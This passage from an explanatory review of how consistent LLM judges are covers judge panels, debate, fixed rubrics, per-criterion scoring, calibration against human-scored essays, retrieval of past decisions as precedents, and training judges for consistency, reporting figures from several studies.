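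More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Giving more weight to more accurate judges, for example, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. In the first collection, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and they were right on about 91% of those. If their errors had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

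Judges from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers shared errors about as strongly as leading models from the same provider. Adding five smaller models, which made different mistakes, to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the smaller models also made many more mistakes. A panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time.

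### Debate

Debate made Sage's judges less consistent in three of the four tests. The exception was Qwen3 30B on the hard set, where the figure fell from 64.9% to 51.8% with debate (lower is more consistent). This improvement is doubtful because Feng and colleagues report a much lower figure, 41.3%, for the same model and set in their main results, and 51.8% is worse than that. Feng and colleagues also tried fewer rounds, different roles and simultaneous speeches, but every variation was less consistent than judging without debate.

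Yang and colleagues got much better results on LLMBar by pairing different models. When Qwen3 4B debated the stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict, to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own, so using it alone would have worked just as well. Pairs of models with similar ability gained between 0.5 and 5 points.

Even the rise after the first round may not come from the arguments. When the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and nobody logged how often this happened. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent improvement could come from readable verdicts replacing these default votes.

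### A fixed rubric for each question

Judges may also contradict themselves because their criteria change between comparisons, which Feng and colleagues call *situational preference*. For example, a judge might use completeness as its criterion when comparing a short answer with a long one, but clarity when comparing two long answers. Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric per question and reuse it for all 15 pairs of answers. This cut order-swap conflicts by 16.1% and violations of a consistent single ranking by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge with order-swap conflicts on 40% of pairs would still have them on about 34%.

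The trial supports using fixed rubrics more than it supports the explanation that judges change criteria from one pair to the next. Such changes would produce circular preferences, but they can't explain conflicting verdicts on the same pair shown in two orders, and these order conflicts caused almost all of Sage's ranking violations. The explanation works better if a judge chooses new criteria on every call, perhaps influenced by the answer it reads first. Alternatively, writing a rubric may help just because the judge reasons more about the question. Having a judge write a new rubric for every comparison would help separate these explanations, since it involves the same extra reasoning without fixing the criteria.

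The reported gains are in consistency, not accuracy. A judge that writes a poor rubric will apply the same poor criteria to every answer. A teacher can reduce that risk by checking the rubric before marking starts, which is much less work than checking the marks.

### One criterion at a time

When a judge gives several marks in one reply, its general impression of an essay can affect all of them, which is called *halo*. A student with good arguments and bad grammar may then get middling marks for both. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score 125 Brazilian essays again, using a separate call for each of the five criteria. Halo was measured by how closely the marks moved together beyond what the statistical model predicted. Its median fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. The trial didn't test whether each mark became more accurate.

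Separate calls can also change how strict a judge is. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each judge checked the conversations against the rules one at a time, and then against all the rules together in a single call. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given the whole set.

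Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates under the two methods. Judges were almost always more lenient when they saw all the rules together. This leniency extended to rules meant to be absolute, such as staying within an agreed scope of action. A platform that switches between the methods will therefore change its standard, even if it keeps the same model and policy.

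Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on a whole set of rules differs from the one implied by its verdicts on each rule, where breaking any rule counts as breaking the set. By this measure, inconsistency rose from about 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of the rise is probably because more rules give a judge more chances to make an error. If a judge wrongly flags just 2% of harmless conversations under each rule, and the errors are independent, it will flag 68% of them under at least one of the 57 rules. The leniency on individual rules shows that something else also contributes.

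Instructions did not reliably reduce inconsistency. Requiring the six judges to write down a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three of them more consistent and two less consistent.

### Calibration with human-scored essays

Calibration corrects a judge's severity. People score a small set of anchor essays, the judge scores the same essays, and the user adjusts all the judge's later marks by the difference:

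corrected mark = judge's mark − (judge's average on the anchors − human average on the anchors)

Sunkavalli tested this on 400 essays left out of the anchor set, repeating the test with 200 random divisions of the data. Without calibration, the judges' typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 191 points on the 1,000-point scale. It fell to 167 with ten anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so the first ten anchors accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction.

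The effect on students near a pass mark was larger. With a pass mark of 600, calibrating Amazon's Nova Lite on 100 anchors cut the share of essays that failed despite having passing human scores from 56% to 10%. But the correction added about 150 points to every Nova Lite mark, so the share that passed despite having failing human scores rose from 1% to 16%. In total, the share of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark fell from 57% to 26%.

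Most of the typical error remained because calibration doesn't reduce pattern noise. Adding a constant to each judge's marks can't make two judges agree about which student wrote better. Some of the remaining error also comes from the human scores. More elaborate corrections helped little. Fitting a straight line reduced the error to 154. Matching the judge's whole range of marks to the human range left it at 178, because that method fitted chance features of the anchor essays.

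Calibration can also keep a change of model from shifting students' marks. Sunkavalli calibrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 anchors. This reduced the false 133-point fall in marks between the two models to 0.1 points on average, although any one calibration was typically off by about 7 points.

Comparing the scores that the old and new versions give the same anchor essays detects such a change with fewer essays and no human scores. With 20 essays, this comparison detected each of Sunkavalli's version changes except the smallest at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of tests. The score differences between versions on individual essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so an average over 20 essays is uncertain by about 10 to 23 points, which is too much to detect a 19-point shift reliably.

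Comparing the judge's agreement with human scores before and after the change was less effective. With 20 essays, that method detected even the 133-point shift only 77% of the time, and it couldn't show whether the new version was harsher or more lenient. Collecting the old marks early is also important, because one of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable during the study when its provider classed it as a legacy model.

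### Showing judges past decisions

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested the use of precedents on comments from three Reddit communities and on toxicity ratings from two groups of people. For each new case, their software found the 15 most similar past cases. A language model then considered each past case separately and decided whether it was similar enough to count as a precedent. The selected precedents automatically determined the verdict.

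In four of the five groups, this method matched the group's real decisions 21 to 33 percentage points more often than giving the model written guidelines did. In the fifth, a Reddit community with unusually permissive moderators, the difference was too small to rule out chance. People who used the same procedure improved by 16 to 23 points in the same four groups. When people read the past cases but decided freely, they did no better in those groups than people with guidelines. Much of the benefit apparently came from making the precedents binding.

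Chen and Zhang measured success by agreement with the group's own decisions, so a method that reproduced a community's prejudices would also score well. Their precedents were a random sample of past cases, including comments that moderators had kept. Majumdar and colleagues' models had a less balanced set of examples, mostly violations of Bluesky's policy, and wrongly flagged more harmless posts when those examples closely resembled the post under review.

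A stored decision can also be wrong. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested this with requests for refunds, repairs and similar benefits under paraphrases of nine real policies. They picked 65 borderline requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and showed the model three near-copies of each as past cases.

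In one request, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six calls. Yao and colleagues then added three precedents that clearly deserved denial, such as one in which the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour. DeepSeek denied the new request in all six calls when the precedents were recorded as denied, and approved it in all six when they were wrongly recorded as approved.

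Across all 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. The effect fell to 22 points with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria should decide the outcome. In a more realistic test, a keyword search chose the precedents from a store of 780 cases. Reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approval rate 25 points towards the wrong decisions.

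Two smaller Claude models and the smallest GPT model also followed the recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues did not detect this effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but past cases still influenced all six Claude and GPT models. When the precedents came without decisions, cases that deserved approval made the models 13 to 41 points *less* likely to approve the new request than cases that deserved denial did. This may be because ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to a stay with no water at all.

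Precedents also reduced accuracy in some tests. On 39 requests where three people had agreed on the answer, retrieved precedents with correct decisions lowered Opus 5.5's agreement with that answer by 20 points and Sol's by 15. This was a harsh test, because the requests were borderline and Yao and colleagues had written the precedents to fall clearly on one side. Still, two people making the same borderline request could get different results depending on which past cases the search found.

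The risk grows if a judge adds its own verdicts to the store. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of more elaborate AI judges, describes systems that organise earlier evaluations into collections of failures or model critiques and use them in later cases. An early mistake in such a collection could affect many later similar cases.

### Training judges to be consistent

Developers can also train the judge to be consistent, as Wu and colleagues did by training a reward model to give paraphrases equal scores. Even general training in evaluation seems to make LLM judges more consistent. Feng and colleagues compared six specially trained judges with the models they came from. On Sage's hard set, five had 21% to 35% fewer order conflicts, and the sixth, JudgeLRM-3B, had 10% more. The most consistent of the six still had conflicts on 44% of pairs, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose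 model.

A more direct method is to reward consistency during training. But if training rewards only consistency, a judge can earn the reward by calling every pair a tie. *J1* (2025) avoids this by including a reward that the judge earns only if it picks the better answer in both orders of presentation. This requires training pairs in which the better answer is known.

Developers often just add both answer orders to the training data. *J4R* (2025) argues that the model then learns from each order separately, and uses a training method designed to link them. It also found that, across 11 judges, consistency was worst on reasoning problems, even though some had been trained against position bias. *FairJudge* (2026) goes beyond answer order, and ends its training with rewards for verdicts that stay the same across evaluation formats.

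A reward for consistency may also measure the wrong thing. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) trained a small Llama model to respond alike to prompts that differed only in details such as the user's gender. The model gave advice rather than verdicts, and its responses became less variable. But the training compared how much information the responses contained, and two equally informative responses could still recommend different jobs.

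Liao and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B to reduce the conflict between its verdicts when it judged rules separately and when it judged them together. They first recorded its separate verdicts on each rule, then rewarded it when its overall verdict matched the one those verdicts implied. On new conversations, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, and it wrote longer explanations. It still used "yes", "no" and "unsure", so it had not simply learned to give the same answer every time.

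Nobody knows whether the new verdicts were more accurate, because there were no correct answers to compare them with. Liao and colleagues say that training the separate verdicts to match the overall ones would have been equally valid. That would have made the judge more lenient, whereas the method they chose made its overall verdicts stricter. Either method would improve consistency, so the developer still has to decide how strict the judge should be.
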